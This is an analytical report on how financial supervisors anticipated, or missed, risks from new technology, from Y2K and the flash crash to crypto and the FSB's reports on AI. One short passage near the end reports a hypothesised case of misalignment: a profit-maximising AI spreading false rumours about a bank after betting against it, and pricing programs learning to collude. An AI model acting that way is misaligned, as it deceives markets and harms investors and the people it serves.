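In a public consultation, an agency publishes questions or a draft rule and reads the replies it receives by a deadline. The SEC's open questions twice came close to identifying problems that later occurred, without relying on special data. But an agency does not have to answer the open questions it asks, and by 2020 the SEC had still not resolved its question about phantom liquidity.

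The market access proposal did better because it contained a draft rule that the commissioners could vote on, and brokers were under a binding duty within two years. Consultation also depends on what respondents already know, and the comments on Regulation NMS contained no hint of trading in microseconds.

### Commissioned foresight: computer trading to 2022

In October 2012 Britain's Government Office for Science published *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, the result of a two-year study of how computer trading might develop by 2022. More than 150 academics and other experts from over 20 countries took part in the study, which was part of the Foresight project. The report drew on more than 50 commissioned papers, which independent specialists had reviewed, and on advice from 350 other people with a stake in the subject.

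The project also ran workshops with the industry in London, Singapore and New York, and one with senior economists. Participants listed forces that could change markets, such as regulation, ageing populations and new technology. RAND Europe, a research institute, turned the results into four scenarios based on whether economies would grow and whether markets would stay open. The Government Office for Science presented these as possible futures for testing policies and did not predict which would happen. The FCA now uses the same technique in its technology research.

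Scenarios are hard to score because at least three of the four are expected to be wrong. But the project also made more direct statements about technology and markets, some of which can be checked.

| Expectation in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fast markets would sometimes lose their buyers for short periods | Correct: Treasury bonds in 2014, exchange-traded funds in 2015 and sterling in 2016 |
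| Individuals might trade on their phones, and many would treat it like betting | Largely correct; trading apps and social media helped drive the GameStop rally of January 2021 |
| Social networks might influence the trading of large institutions | Partly correct; in the GameStop case small investors led |
| Programs designed by computers could replace those designed by people | Not yet clear; trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work |
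| Water futures and insurance bonds for countries might become new kinds of asset | Water futures began trading in 2020, but the scenarios left out crypto-assets |

Biancotti describes how shares in GameStop, a video game retailer, rose more than twentyfold in under a month while members of online communities bought them and urged each other on. The Foresight scenarios included both the phones and the social networks but did not combine them. The judgment on AI comes from *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a senior Bank of England official.

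The project's assessment of possible rules has held up better than its scenarios. Its experts supported circuit breakers, especially ones that act before a bad trade, and wanted linked markets to coordinate them during stress. The uncoordinated halt in sterling futures four years later supports the advice on coordination. The experts also doubted that requiring firms to notify supervisors of their algorithms would be worth the cost. The CFTC later spent years arguing over access to trading firms' code before giving up.

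The European Union's trading law of 2014, MiFID II, matched only some of this advice. It required synchronised clocks, as the project had recommended, but also agreements with market makers and limits on the number of orders per trade, both of which the project had thought likely to cause problems. Foresight helped rule-makers notice new developments and gave them better evidence, but it is hard to trace any particular rule to it.

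### The year 2000 problem

Many old programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900 and get every date calculation wrong. The FFIEC, the council that coordinates American bank supervisors, first alerted the industry to the problem in June 1996. A month later the FDIC, in *Risks Involving Computer Systems* (1996), told bank chief executives that examiners would review each bank's plan for the date change.

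Supervisors then set deadlines. They expected banks to list their core computer functions and set priorities by the end of September 1997. Brokers had to file progress reports in August 1998 and April 1999, and some also needed a report from an outside accountant, according to FINRA's *Y2000 Update* (1999). The international committees for banking, payments, insurance and securities sponsored a joint council on the Y2K problem, chaired by Patrikis of the New York Fed (Patrikis 1998).

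In April 1999 almost 400 securities firms tested their systems together for the Year 2000 date change, at a cost of more than $100 million (SEC (1999)). Only four errors caused by the date appeared. In *Remarks to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion*, SEC chair Levitt (1999) also reported that the agency had made nearly 4,500 on-site reviews of fund companies and investment advisers since 1998 and found weak preparations at 3% of them.

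The SEC could also credibly threaten to close brokers that weren't ready. Brokers had to fix their critical systems by 31 August 1999, or certify that they would by 15 November. Thirteen smaller brokers missed the first date. A broker that missed the second would have to stop taking new business and wind down by 1 December, and the SEC said it would sue any that refused. Bank supervisors had already given 99% of institutions their top rating by the end of June (FFIEC's *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999)).

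Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of small faults, including double billing by some credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The United States had spent about $100 billion on preparations, and the committee judged the expense necessary.

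#### Was the threat exaggerated?

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the worldwide Y2K spending was unproductive or misdirected. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009, signed "John Q"), he complained that governments relied on anecdotes and on consultants who stood to gain, and never commissioned a serious scientific study.

The best evidence in Quiggin's *Y2K* was available before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, when their repairs were unfinished. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would come before 2000, so if a disaster was coming, many systems should have failed in 1999. Quiggin recalls that the lack of serious incidents led a minority to predict a non-event. This minority favoured fixing most faults as they appeared, except in systems where exact timing was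 essential.

Forecasts of how many chips built into machinery would fail were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, or 10 chips per million.

Sceptics point out that countries which did little came through just as well, but this is weak evidence against the spending because those countries benefited from work done elsewhere. Software companies distributed their repairs worldwide, which protected countries that had taken less care (The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*). The Senate committee adds that late starters learned from earlier ones, and that some set their clocks back. American spending was also not unusual, as some analysts put Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands at about the same amount per person.

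Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* quotes Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on the preparations, as estimating that 80% to 90% of the money was well spent. His figure is a guess. Settling the matter would require comparing similar systems with and without repairs, which nobody has done. The April 1999 test cannot settle it because it found four errors after the firms had already repaired their systems.

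Most likely, the Y2K bug was real, the repairs in finance were largely sensible, and much of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. For supervisors, though, the campaign is the clearest success in the table. They identified how the bug would cause failures early on, measured every firm's progress and could close firms that fell behind. They also had advantages that no other case offered. The date was fixed, firms could test for the fault by setting their clocks forward, existing law was strong enough, and nobody made money from leaving the bug in place.

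### Auditors and accident inquiries

Outside auditors check whether an agency could detect a new threat, as the GAO did with exchange computers around 1990, but they rarely discover one themselves. Progress is slow because auditors can embarrass an agency but cannot order it to act.

Inquiries after accidents have much better evidence because investigators can demand trading records. Public anger also makes agencies willing to act. The first trading pauses for single shares arrived faster than any remedy that came from a consultation. One inquiry, the SEC staff report of March 1987, also contained a genuine warning. But inquiries tend to lead to fixes only in the market that broke, as happened with the SEC's fixes for shares after 2010.

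### Surveys, innovation offices and sandboxes

Adoption surveys, which ask firms what technologies they use, are useful for tracking growth. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms about AI since 2019. But a survey misses firms that nobody thought to ask, as the undercount of Chinese lending platforms showed. The year 2000 forms worked better because every broker had to answer, some needed an accountant to confirm their answers, and brokers faced consequences for bad answers.

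Innovation offices talk to firms that are developing new products, and some central banks staff theirs with crypto experts and AI engineers. Many of these offices also run a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products on real customers under supervision. In principle, a sandbox lets officials see a product's faults while it still has few customers.

The best-known study of sandboxes, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), measured how much capital firms raised, not whether sandboxes helped supervisors anticipate new technology. British firms that entered the FCA's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. The economists attributed this partly to investors knowing more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs.

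This is good evidence that a sandbox helps start-ups, but it cannot show whether the FCA learned of any danger sooner or whether customers lost less money. The FCA also chooses which firms to admit, so some of them might have attracted investors anyway, although the comparison tries to allow for this. To test whether sandboxes give early warning, researchers would need to record which risks officials first saw there and whether they then changed a rule for firms outside.

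Firms with something to hide are unlikely to apply to a sandbox, so supervisors would probably have learned very little from one about Alameda's access to FTX customers' money.

### Annual threat reports

US law requires the Financial Stability Oversight Council to report every year on potential emerging threats to financial stability (*2025 FSOC Annual Report*, 2025). The first report, in 2011, named more than 30 threats. In *Financial Stability* (2012), GAO criticised that report for not ranking them, and criticised both the 2011 and 2012 reports for mixing current threats with emerging ones. The Council had no consistent process for deciding which threats to include. In *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014), GAO found that the Council still needed to make improvements.

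The GAO closed this recommendation as "not implemented" because other bodies had done the work. Since November 2018 the Federal Reserve has published a twice-yearly stability report, which ranks near-term risks by how often survey respondents mention them. The Office of Financial Research, which supports the Council, publishes a colour-coded chart of 58 indicators. Both are clearer than the old list. But a ranking by mentions measures what people already worry about, so it is least useful for a danger that almost nobody has imagined, such as depositors trying to empty a bank in two days. The GAO said it had not assessed whether the indicators could anticipate trouble.

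In one annual report, the Financial Stability Oversight Council listed online lending and distributed ledgers, the technology behind crypto-assets, as new sources of risk (American Banker's *FSOC finds fintech may pose risks to financial stability*). The Council also made recommendations about interest-rate risk before that risk helped bring down banks in 2023. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) suggested that the Council look at how it had followed up on those recommendations.

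The Council gives non-binding advice in its reports, and it can also formally recommend that supervisors apply new standards to a financial activity. It has made such a recommendation once, in 2012, and has never used its power to designate an activity as important to the whole system. Its staff told the GAO that annual reports and other means could deal with most risks, but this is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2023. In March 2026, the GAO still found that the Council had no regular process for reviewing its own effectiveness.

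#### Do stability reports predict trouble?

Correa, Garud and colleagues, in *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (2017), counted positive and negative words in the stability reports of 30 countries. They found a gloomier tone helped predict banking crises. So the reports probably contain some information about banks.

But tone is a crude measure because it doesn't show whether central banks named the right danger. A report can be gloomy about mortgages, for example, just before an exchange collapses. Most of the crises in the study's period were also part of one global event, so it has fewer independent tests than one would expect from 30 countries. The method is harder to apply to new technology, which the reports may mention in only one paragraph.

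A proper test would count both misses and false alarms. Suppose a council names 30 threats, and four serious shocks occur over the next five years, three of them on the list. The council foresaw 75% of the shocks, but only 10% of its warnings came true. If it had named 300 threats, it might have foreseen all four shocks, but the list would have been too long for supervisors to use. Nobody can calculate these figures for the Council without first deciding how specific a warning must be to count and how long it has to come true.

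### Market-wide simulations

The Bank of England tried a different approach in June 2023, when it launched its system-wide exploratory scenario. It used the exercise to study how banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses would react to each other in a shock, whereas an ordinary stress test measures whether each bank would survive one. About 50 firms took part, and the Bank of England (2024) estimated that they accounted for over 60% of trading in British government bonds (gilts).

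The exercise was designed to find plans that make sense for one firm but fail when every firm follows them. Suppose five funds each plan to raise £2 billion in a crisis by borrowing from the same bank, with gilts as security. Each plan works on its own, but the bank will lend only £4 billion in total, so the funds end up £6 billion short and have to sell bonds at the same time. Portfolio insurers made much the same mistake in 1987.

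The Bank gave the firms a two-week story in which geopolitical tension shook markets and a hedge fund defaulted. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra interest that sound companies pay over the government rose by 1.3 points. The exercise then had two rounds:

1. Non-banks modelled their losses day by day and explained what they would do. Banks said how much they would lend and trade. The Bank added up the answers and looked for expectations that did not match.
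2. The Bank and other supervisors told firms about the mismatches and made the scenario worse, partly to reflect what the firms had said they would do. The firms then revised their plans.

Non-banks had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for more security after prices move. Many expected to borrow more cash against their gilts than banks were prepared to lend. The gilt market coped, partly because supervisors had required some pension funds' investment vehicles to hold safety buffers after a crisis in 2022. The sterling corporate bond market did not, because sellers arrived much faster than buyers.

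Some of those sales came from pension schemes raising money to refill the same buffers. A rule that made one market safer had put pressure on another, and a supervisor looking at only one of them might have missed the connection.

The Bank was open about the exercise's limits. Firms gave their own accounts of what they would do, and real traders may behave worse. The sample leaned towards large firms, and the scenario simplified high-speed trading. The positions dated from 31 October 2023. During 2024 hedge funds went from lending cash in the gilt market to borrowing heavily, so some of the results were out of date when the Bank published them in November 2024. Because officials chose the shock, the exercise could show how trouble would spread but not where it would start.

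The exercise had a modest immediate effect on policy. The Bank was already creating a facility to lend directly to some non-banks in a gilt crisis, and the exercise supported the case for it. Bloomberg's *Non-Banks Are Underprepared for Times of Crisis, BOE Warns* (2024) reported that the Bank promised measures without specifying new policies. The exercise may have had more effect on the firms, which learned that their plans relied on loans they would not get. The Bank started a second exercise, on private markets, in December 2025 (Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*), and is experimenting with simulations of AI trading agents.

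### False alarms

The forecast of mass chip failures is the clearest false alarm in this record. Fears that lending platforms would endanger the British or American financial system have also not come true so far. The Council's lists of threats must contain many other false alarms, but nobody has counted them.

Officials in these cases were more often too reassuring than too alarmed, but a list made up mostly of disasters was bound to show that.

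Some false alarms are more expensive than others. The FSB's worries about platforms cost very little. The year 2000 campaign cost far more, though it left firms with some lasting benefit, since many discovered that they had no accurate list of their computer systems and had to make one. The campaign probably also damaged officials' credibility somewhat, because commentators quickly decided that the public had been fooled.

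### Noticing, data and action

| Practice | Noticing | Data | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultations | Good, but often late | Little | Weak without a draft rule |
| Commissioned foresight | Good | Little new data on individual firms | Hard to trace |
| Outside audit | Finds weak agencies, rarely new threats | Some | Slow |
| Adoption surveys | Modest | Good if every firm must answer | Weak without a deadline |
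| Innovation offices and sandboxes | Plausible but unmeasured | Only on firms that join | Helps firms raise money; no evidence on preventing harm |
| Annual threat reports | Broad, with little ranking | Good indicators, largely untested | Weak |
| Inquiries after accidents | Good for the market that broke | The best trading records | Strong and fast, but after the harm |
| Market-wide simulations | Good on how firms affect each other | Strong, but dates quickly | Modest so far |

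Early noticing was easier to improve than data collection or action before harm, and consultations and expert projects improved it fairly cheaply. Data improved most when supervisors could compel answers. Only the year 2000 campaign combined early noticing, compulsory data and action before the harm, and that action depended on the SEC's power to close a broker that was not ready. Most technologies do not come with a deadline, as the year 2000 problem did, but a supervisor with enough legal power can set one by requiring firms to pass a joint test by a certain date or stop using the product.

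## Why warnings were missed or not acted on

Warnings can fail in three ways: nobody sees how a new technology could do harm, somebody sees it but does not reach the people with the power to act, or those people hear the warning and do too little. Some earlier cases involved more than one of these failures.

| Case | Failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1987 | Not heard, then not acted on | The staff's scenario sat in a reassuring report until Ruder's speech, thirteen days before the crash |
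| Exchange computers | Not acted on enough | The SEC's standards stayed voluntary |
| Race for speed after 2005 | Not seen | Rule-makers were thinking in seconds |
| Flash crash, whole market | Not acted on | The SEC had only just finished collecting replies to its question |
| Flash crash, single shares | Not seen | Nobody expected trades at a penny |
| Knight Capital | Not acted on | The rule existed, but Knight broke it and no examiner caught this in time |
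| Treasury bonds, 2014 | Not seen | Supervisors had drawn lessons for shares only |
| Exchange-traded funds, 2015 | Not seen | Nobody expected price bands to slow a recovery |
| Sterling, 2016 | Not seen, and in part not heard | Nobody foresaw the option dealers' selling; advice to coordinate trading halts had no effect here |
| Chinese lending platforms | Not acted on in time | Investors had already lent too much |
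| Lendy | Not acted on in time | The FCA knew of the faults and authorised the firm |
| Pandemic loans | Not heard | Central bankers gave the warning, and the SBA ran the programme |
| TerraUSD | Not seen | Officials described runs on reserves, which it barely had |
| FTX | Not acted on | American agencies named the danger and proposed nothing for trading platforms |
| Silvergate | Not seen | Officials counted the crypto that banks owned, not the deposits that crypto firms could withdraw |
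| Signature | Not acted on | Supervisors issued statements only |
| Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) | Not acted on; speed not seen | Examiners recorded the weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time |

Unheard warnings seem rare in this list, but they are also the hardest to find afterwards. Much of the evidence on these cases comes from speeches and rule proposals, which seldom mention a warning memo that nobody read. An inquiry with access to internal papers can find more such warnings.

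### What the IMF missed before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies rather than overseeing firms, and one of its main jobs is to warn those countries of danger. The 2008 crisis grew partly out of American mortgages that lenders had bundled into securities and sold on, an innovation in contracts more than in computers. This report includes the case because the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) is an unusually frank official study of why an institution failed to warn of a crisis.

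The office works independently of the IMF's management. It focused on 2004 to 2007 and asked whether staff had identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis, and what they had told member countries. It did not blame the IMF for failing to predict the crisis's date or size. The evaluators read internal and public documents, interviewed staff, Board members and national officials, and checked the accounts against each other. They discarded unusual opinions unless other evidence supported them. They also used hindsight openly, so their study may make some remarks look more prescient than they were.

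They found all three kinds of failure. IMF staff did not discuss falling standards in American mortgage lending until the crisis had begun, although the FBI had warned of a mortgage fraud "epidemic" in 2004. Staff did mention other risks in the IMF's twice-yearly report on financial stability, but only in general terms, without estimating their scale, and under an optimistic headline. In a survey, almost half the respondents from departments that dealt with individual countries said they seldom or never used the report.

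The clearest unheeded warning came from the IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, at a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005. Rajan argued that new financial products could spread risk and still leave countries more exposed, because a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its work programme in response. Insiders usually said this was because colleagues had thought the danger improbable. Some added that others at the IMF had not wanted Rajan to take the lead on financial questions.

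Other warnings did reach senior levels. In spring 2005 a member of the IMF's Board said that the staff's favourable assessment described only "the calm before the storm". Board members also wanted the IMF to include rich countries in its regular exercise for spotting vulnerable economies, but it left them out.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close group to reason from shared assumptions without questioning them. IMF economists widely believed that markets would discipline themselves and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. They also deferred to American and British officials, who had better data and large staffs. Several senior people thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional view that proved wrong.

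In their reply (IMF 2011), IMF staff accepted the thrust of the recommendations but called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". Most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. The economists whom the evaluators praised for their foresight had American or British doctorates, so more diversity would not obviously have helped. The staff were defending themselves, but their objection is reasonable, because groupthink is easy to diagnose once a group has turned out to be wrong. The findings on career incentives and lack of follow-up are firmer, because an institution can check for these problems in any year. They also seem hard to fix, since the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) still listed departments working in isolation and weak attention to risk among the IMF's recurring problems.

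Calm markets seem to explain why supervisors overlook a danger better than why they fail to act on one they have already written down. Each quiet year looks like more evidence for a shared assumption, and in 1987 Commissioner Cox relied on fifty quiet years. But calm did not stop the SEC from asking about phantom liquidity in January 2010, when trading was cheap and orderly, and supervisors were slow to act on SVB during 2022 even though interest rates were rising fast and crypto firms were failing.

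### Gaps between agencies

None of the six supervisors in contact with the FTX group could see both the exchange and Alameda, and this split oversight hid the missing money. A 2020 Oxford Law Blogs post gives a reason to expect more such cases. Financial products are concepts rather than physical objects, so firms can vary them almost endlessly, and new ones regularly cross the boundaries that lawmakers drew around "banking" in an earlier era.

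Agencies are also slow to close gaps they know about. The Brady commission asked for one coordinating agency in 1988. The SEC and CFTC signed a memorandum on sharing information in 2018 and another, on harmonising their rules, in March 2026. According to the GAO, the 2026 memorandum covers areas including product definitions, exchanges registered with both agencies and a framework for crypto-assets.

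Gaps in legal authority cannot explain every warning that was missed or not acted on. Knight, Lendy and SVB each had a supervisor with ample legal power, and supervisors stopped Libra without first having to change the regulatory perimeter.

### Data that arrive too late

Supervisors often collect detailed records only after something has gone wrong, when they know which ones to ask for. The SEC did this after the market falls of 1986 and 2010.

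The IMF's evaluators and staff disagreed about how much the lack of data mattered. The staff said that they had lacked information on individual banks and on risks held off banks' books, and that national supervisors had resisted sharing it. With that information, they might have seen whether bundling mortgages was spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators replied, in effect, that staff had ignored or misread many figures they already had, such as the growth of credit. Their best evidence is the IMF's April 2008 estimate that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, which staff produced without access to any more data. The staff could therefore have made a rough estimate earlier if they had thought it worthwhile, though better data would have improved it.

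Supervisors had the data on SVB, and recent evidence makes their delay look worse. A review that the Federal Reserve announced in September 2026 found that its staff "knew, or should have known" about key vulnerabilities, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has said staff knew of the major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure. That would be by around June 2022, five months before the first formal finding on interest-rate risk.

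The new review relies on old evidence, however. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes its preliminary findings, by the firm Starling Trust Sciences, as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The officials involved also had a stake in which period was blamed. Michael Barr led the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, which blamed 2019 rule changes and a less assertive culture. KQED reported that Barr's predecessor had overseen those changes and that Barr took over in July 2022. Bowman's nine months cover almost exactly the period when Barr was in charge. Both accounts could easily be true, but each draws attention to a period when someone else was in charge.

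### Small markets and small staffs

Supervisors have limited time and tend to spend it on large markets. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) saw no compelling risk to financial stability from new financial technology (Allen 2020, *Driverless Finance*), and in 2018 it took much the same view of crypto-assets. Allen, a law professor, warns that a product can go from "too small to care" to "too big to fail" very quickly, and the stablecoin TerraUSD later grew sixfold in six months.

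Supervisors can also underestimate the risk from a market when they compare its size with that of the whole financial system. Biancotti points out that crypto makes up less than 1% of the world's financial assets but is already larger than the market for subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) was when the crisis began in 2007. Even very large markets can get too little attention, as gaps in oversight of the US Treasury market showed in 2014.

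A shortage of technical staff is also a well-supported explanation. The strongest evidence is that the agencies struggled to hire experts on exchange computers around 1990. Biancotti wants supervisors to hire computer scientists and people who understand online culture.

Supervisors did not need an expert on every program to handle the year 2000 problem, because they largely required firms to test their own systems and report the results. Testing Knight Capital's order limits would not have required reading code either. Expertise also helps only if colleagues respect it. The IMF employed financial specialists, but its evaluators found that the economists who dominated the institution undervalued them.

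### How long a rule takes

Even after an agency hears a warning and decides to act, it has to propose a rule, read comments, vote and give firms time to comply. Two SEC rules show how long this can take. The SEC created the consolidated audit trail, which records share orders and trades, in response to the flash crash. It adopted Regulation SCI, which sets standards for exchanges' computers, in response to a series of computer failures. For Regulation SCI, the delay is measured here from Knight Capital's computer failure.

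| Stage | Consolidated audit trail | Months since event | Regulation SCI | Months since event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | May 2010 | 0 | August 2012 | 0 |
| Proposal | May 2010 | Less than 1 | March 2013 | 7 |
| Adoption | July 2012 | 26 | November 2014 | 27 |
| Operation | June 2020 | 121 | November 2015 | 39 |

Regulation SCI and the audit trail took almost the same time to adopt, but Regulation SCI took effect 12 months after adoption and the audit trail 95 months after. Each exchange could comply with Regulation SCI by improving its own computers, whereas the audit trail required competing exchanges, which had little reason to hurry, to agree on a joint plan, hire a contractor and build a shared system.

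If the SEC had proposed a rule on vanishing liquidity in January 2010 instead of asking a question, and had moved at the same pace, it would have adopted the rule around March 2012, nearly two years after the flash crash.

Litigation is no quicker. The SEC subpoenaed Terraform's co-founder over a different product in September 2021. TerraUSD collapsed about eight months later, and the SEC won its jury verdict 31 months after the subpoena.

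Slow procedure explains less in cases like SVB and Lendy, where supervisors already had the powers they needed. Regulators can also act quickly, as they did in 2010 when they introduced the first single-share trading pauses.

### Industry pressure and the wish for innovation

Money market funds are the clearest example of an industry holding off regulation. These funds invest in short-term debt, and people use them much like bank accounts. Robertson (2023), in *For Regulators, It's All About Timing*, recounts that some commentators saw the danger well before 2008. The funds ran into trouble in September 2008 and again in March 2020. After the first crisis, the industry, by then worth trillions of dollars, defeated strict rules, and the modest reforms that passed may have made the second crisis worse.

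Governments can also promote a product themselves, as China's and Britain's did with lending platforms. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that supervisors should leave such promotion to others because the private sector will always innovate, and notes that very few supervisors have a legal duty to promote innovation. But British and Chinese supervisors were following their governments' wishes, so a narrower legal duty might not have changed much.

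Industry pressure does not always succeed, and it is sometimes justified. Facebook was one of the richest companies in the world but could not overcome opposition to Libra, which had no users yet to defend it. The trading firms that fought Regulation AT were self-interested, but they were probably right to object to its source code provisions.

Supervisors may also hold back without any pressure. IMF staff reported no overt American attempt to change their messages, yet many censored themselves because they expected management to side with large member countries.

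### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people who want to control a technology face a dilemma. Early on, they could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms and customers depend on it, and control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many people cite this passage but ignore the remedies Collingridge proposed, which include keeping alternatives available, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

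Crypto-assets fit the dilemma well. Robertson notes that the market operated in a legal grey area for fifteen years and grew from nothing to about a trillion dollars. When the SEC then took a hard line, the industry could call it unfair, which would have been much harder to do when the first exchanges opened.

But the dilemma varies in severity. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of factory may be hard to understand, but its smoke behaves like other smoke.

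In finance, the harms that officials named in advance were mostly old ones in new settings, such as runs, an exchange using its customers' money, or lenders earning fees on loans they did not have to stand behind. The harms they missed were more often new, such as trading races measured in microseconds or a coin that depended on a second token. Silvergate was an exception, because officials missed an ordinary run by its depositors. Supervisors can therefore anticipate more harms by asking which old failures a new product could repeat. They will still miss some, and traders make the task harder by changing their behaviour in response to the rules.

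### The case for waiting

Unlike most supervisors, Allen argues that uncertainty is a reason to get involved while financial algorithms are still new, for example by approving them before use. Allen says the article sets out the dangers and leaves the benefits for others to discuss.

Waiting does have benefits, however. An early rule can fix the wrong thing, as the SEC's trade-through rule did in 2005. A rule also has less harm to prevent when a market is small (Robertson, 2023, *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope*).

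Many feared harms never came, including mass computer chip failures in 2000 and a British or American banking crisis caused by lending platforms. Civilian nuclear reactors have killed far fewer people than feared, but engineers built in several layers of protection, so the record of nuclear power supports early precaution at least as much as waiting.

Warnings also lose their force if there are too many of them. IMF staff made this point in response to evaluators who wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of stressing danger. The staff feared that they would start reciting risks as a formality and that countries would stop listening.

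An invented example shows what the choice between early rules and waiting depends on. Ten new products appear, and one of them will eventually cost customers £500 million. Early rules cost £30 million per product, or £300 million for all ten, and prevent the loss if they address the right fault. If the supervisor waits, the harmful product becomes apparent after £200 million of losses, and a single £30 million rule prevents the rest. Waiting is then cheaper, at £230 million. But the industry might block the later rule, in which case customers lose the full £500 million. If the chance of that exceeds about 26%, early rules have the lower expected cost, provided that they address the right fault. If they do so only half the time, their expected total cost is £550 million, which is more than the £500 million lost by doing nothing.

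Exchange-traded funds are the best real example in favor of patience. The SEC let them operate under individual exemptions from the early 1990s and wrote a general rule only in 2019. Robertson judges that the plain versions, which hold most of the money, have done little social harm, though the August 2015 episode did cost people who sold that morning. Money market funds also had the SEC's formal permission, but they became too powerful to regulate firmly. Robertson finds no simple test for when a product reaches that point, but does find that supervisors have fewer options as the market grows. Regulation ATS partly avoided the problem because its duties increased automatically with the size of a trading system, so the SEC did not have to win a new argument each time.

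## What supervisors foresaw about AI, 2017 to 2026

AI allows a fairer test of supervisors' foresight than past crashes and bank failures do, because people searched for warnings of those only after they knew what had gone wrong. Supervisors have published warnings about AI since 2017, and AI has caused no financial crisis so far, so nobody can yet pick out the warnings that came true. One warning had an early test in spring 2026, when AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software.

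### Three reports from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has published three main reports on AI. The first, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), describes itself as "necessarily a horizon-scanning piece". It drew on research, the work of member authorities and two workshops with people from seven financial institutions, six AI firms, three large technology companies and two industry bodies. Its main subject was machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and improve with experience. Lenders were using it to judge borrowers, and hedge funds were using it to look for trading signals.

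The second was the Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then anyone could use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. South Africa, as G20 president, then asked how supervisors could track AI, and the Board responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

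| Danger | November 2017 | November 2024 | How authorities watched it in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few technology suppliers | Named as a future problem | One of four main vulnerabilities | Many asked firms about suppliers, but few asked how critical the services were |
| Firms' models reacting alike | Named, with no evidence of it yet | One of the four | Few collected any data |
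| Models that nobody can explain | Named | One of the four, together with poor data and weak governance | Many asked firms about it in surveys |
| Cyber-attacks | Mainly something for firms to check before using AI | One of the four | Many counted cyber incidents of all kinds |

The 2017 report explained how the first three could cause harm. If a major AI supplier failed, many firms could lose the same service at once. If many firms relied on the same data and programs, a shock could hit them "as if it were a single node", even if they were thousands of separate companies. And if people did not understand why their programs were making certain trades, they might all switch the programs off at once, then each wait for others to restart first. Something similar happened to individual shares in the flash crash of 2010.

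Among supervisors' concerns about AI, cyber-attacks gained the most prominence. In 2017 the FSB gave the subject little space, though it mentioned that criminals might exploit the predictable behaviour of trading programs to manipulate prices. In 2024 it expected generative AI to make attacks more frequent, more novel and more successful.

The FSB also added three dangers in 2024. The first was fraud, for example with faked voices or identity documents. In 2017 it had discussed fraud mainly as something AI could help detect. The second was disinformation that could start a bank run or a flash crash. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, seems to have briefly moved American share prices. The third was misalignment, meaning AI systems that do not work as intended or that break legal and regulatory standards. An AI system told to maximise profit might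 spread false rumours about a bank after betting that the bank's shares would fall. The FSB had touched on this subject in 2017 when it asked whether trading programs might collude, and how anyone would prove intent if they did. By 2024 researchers had shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

The FSB mostly described what could happen, so no event could prove those statements wrong. Its discussion of models reacting alike was more useful because it tied the danger to how firms used language models, which supervisors could check. The FSB expected minimal effects if firms used them mainly to draft documents and look things up, but thought the effects could be significant if firms used them widely to develop investment strategies and manage risk. It also pointed out that AI might make markets safer by helping investors develop more varied strategies.

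#### Eight years of missing data

In 2017 the FSB described data on the use of AI as "largely unavailable". In 2024 it found that some national authorities had data, but mostly irregular snapshots of narrow groups of firms. In 2025 it judged that monitoring was "still at an early stage".

The 2025 judgment rests on a survey of FSB members, which drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most authorities collected some data on the use of AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Firms usually did not have to answer. Definitions also varied, so one bank may report a model it bought and adapted as a supplier's, while another reports such a model as its own. This makes any figure for dependence on suppliers unreliable. Many suppliers are outside the regulatory perimeter, so authorities cannot simply ask them for data.

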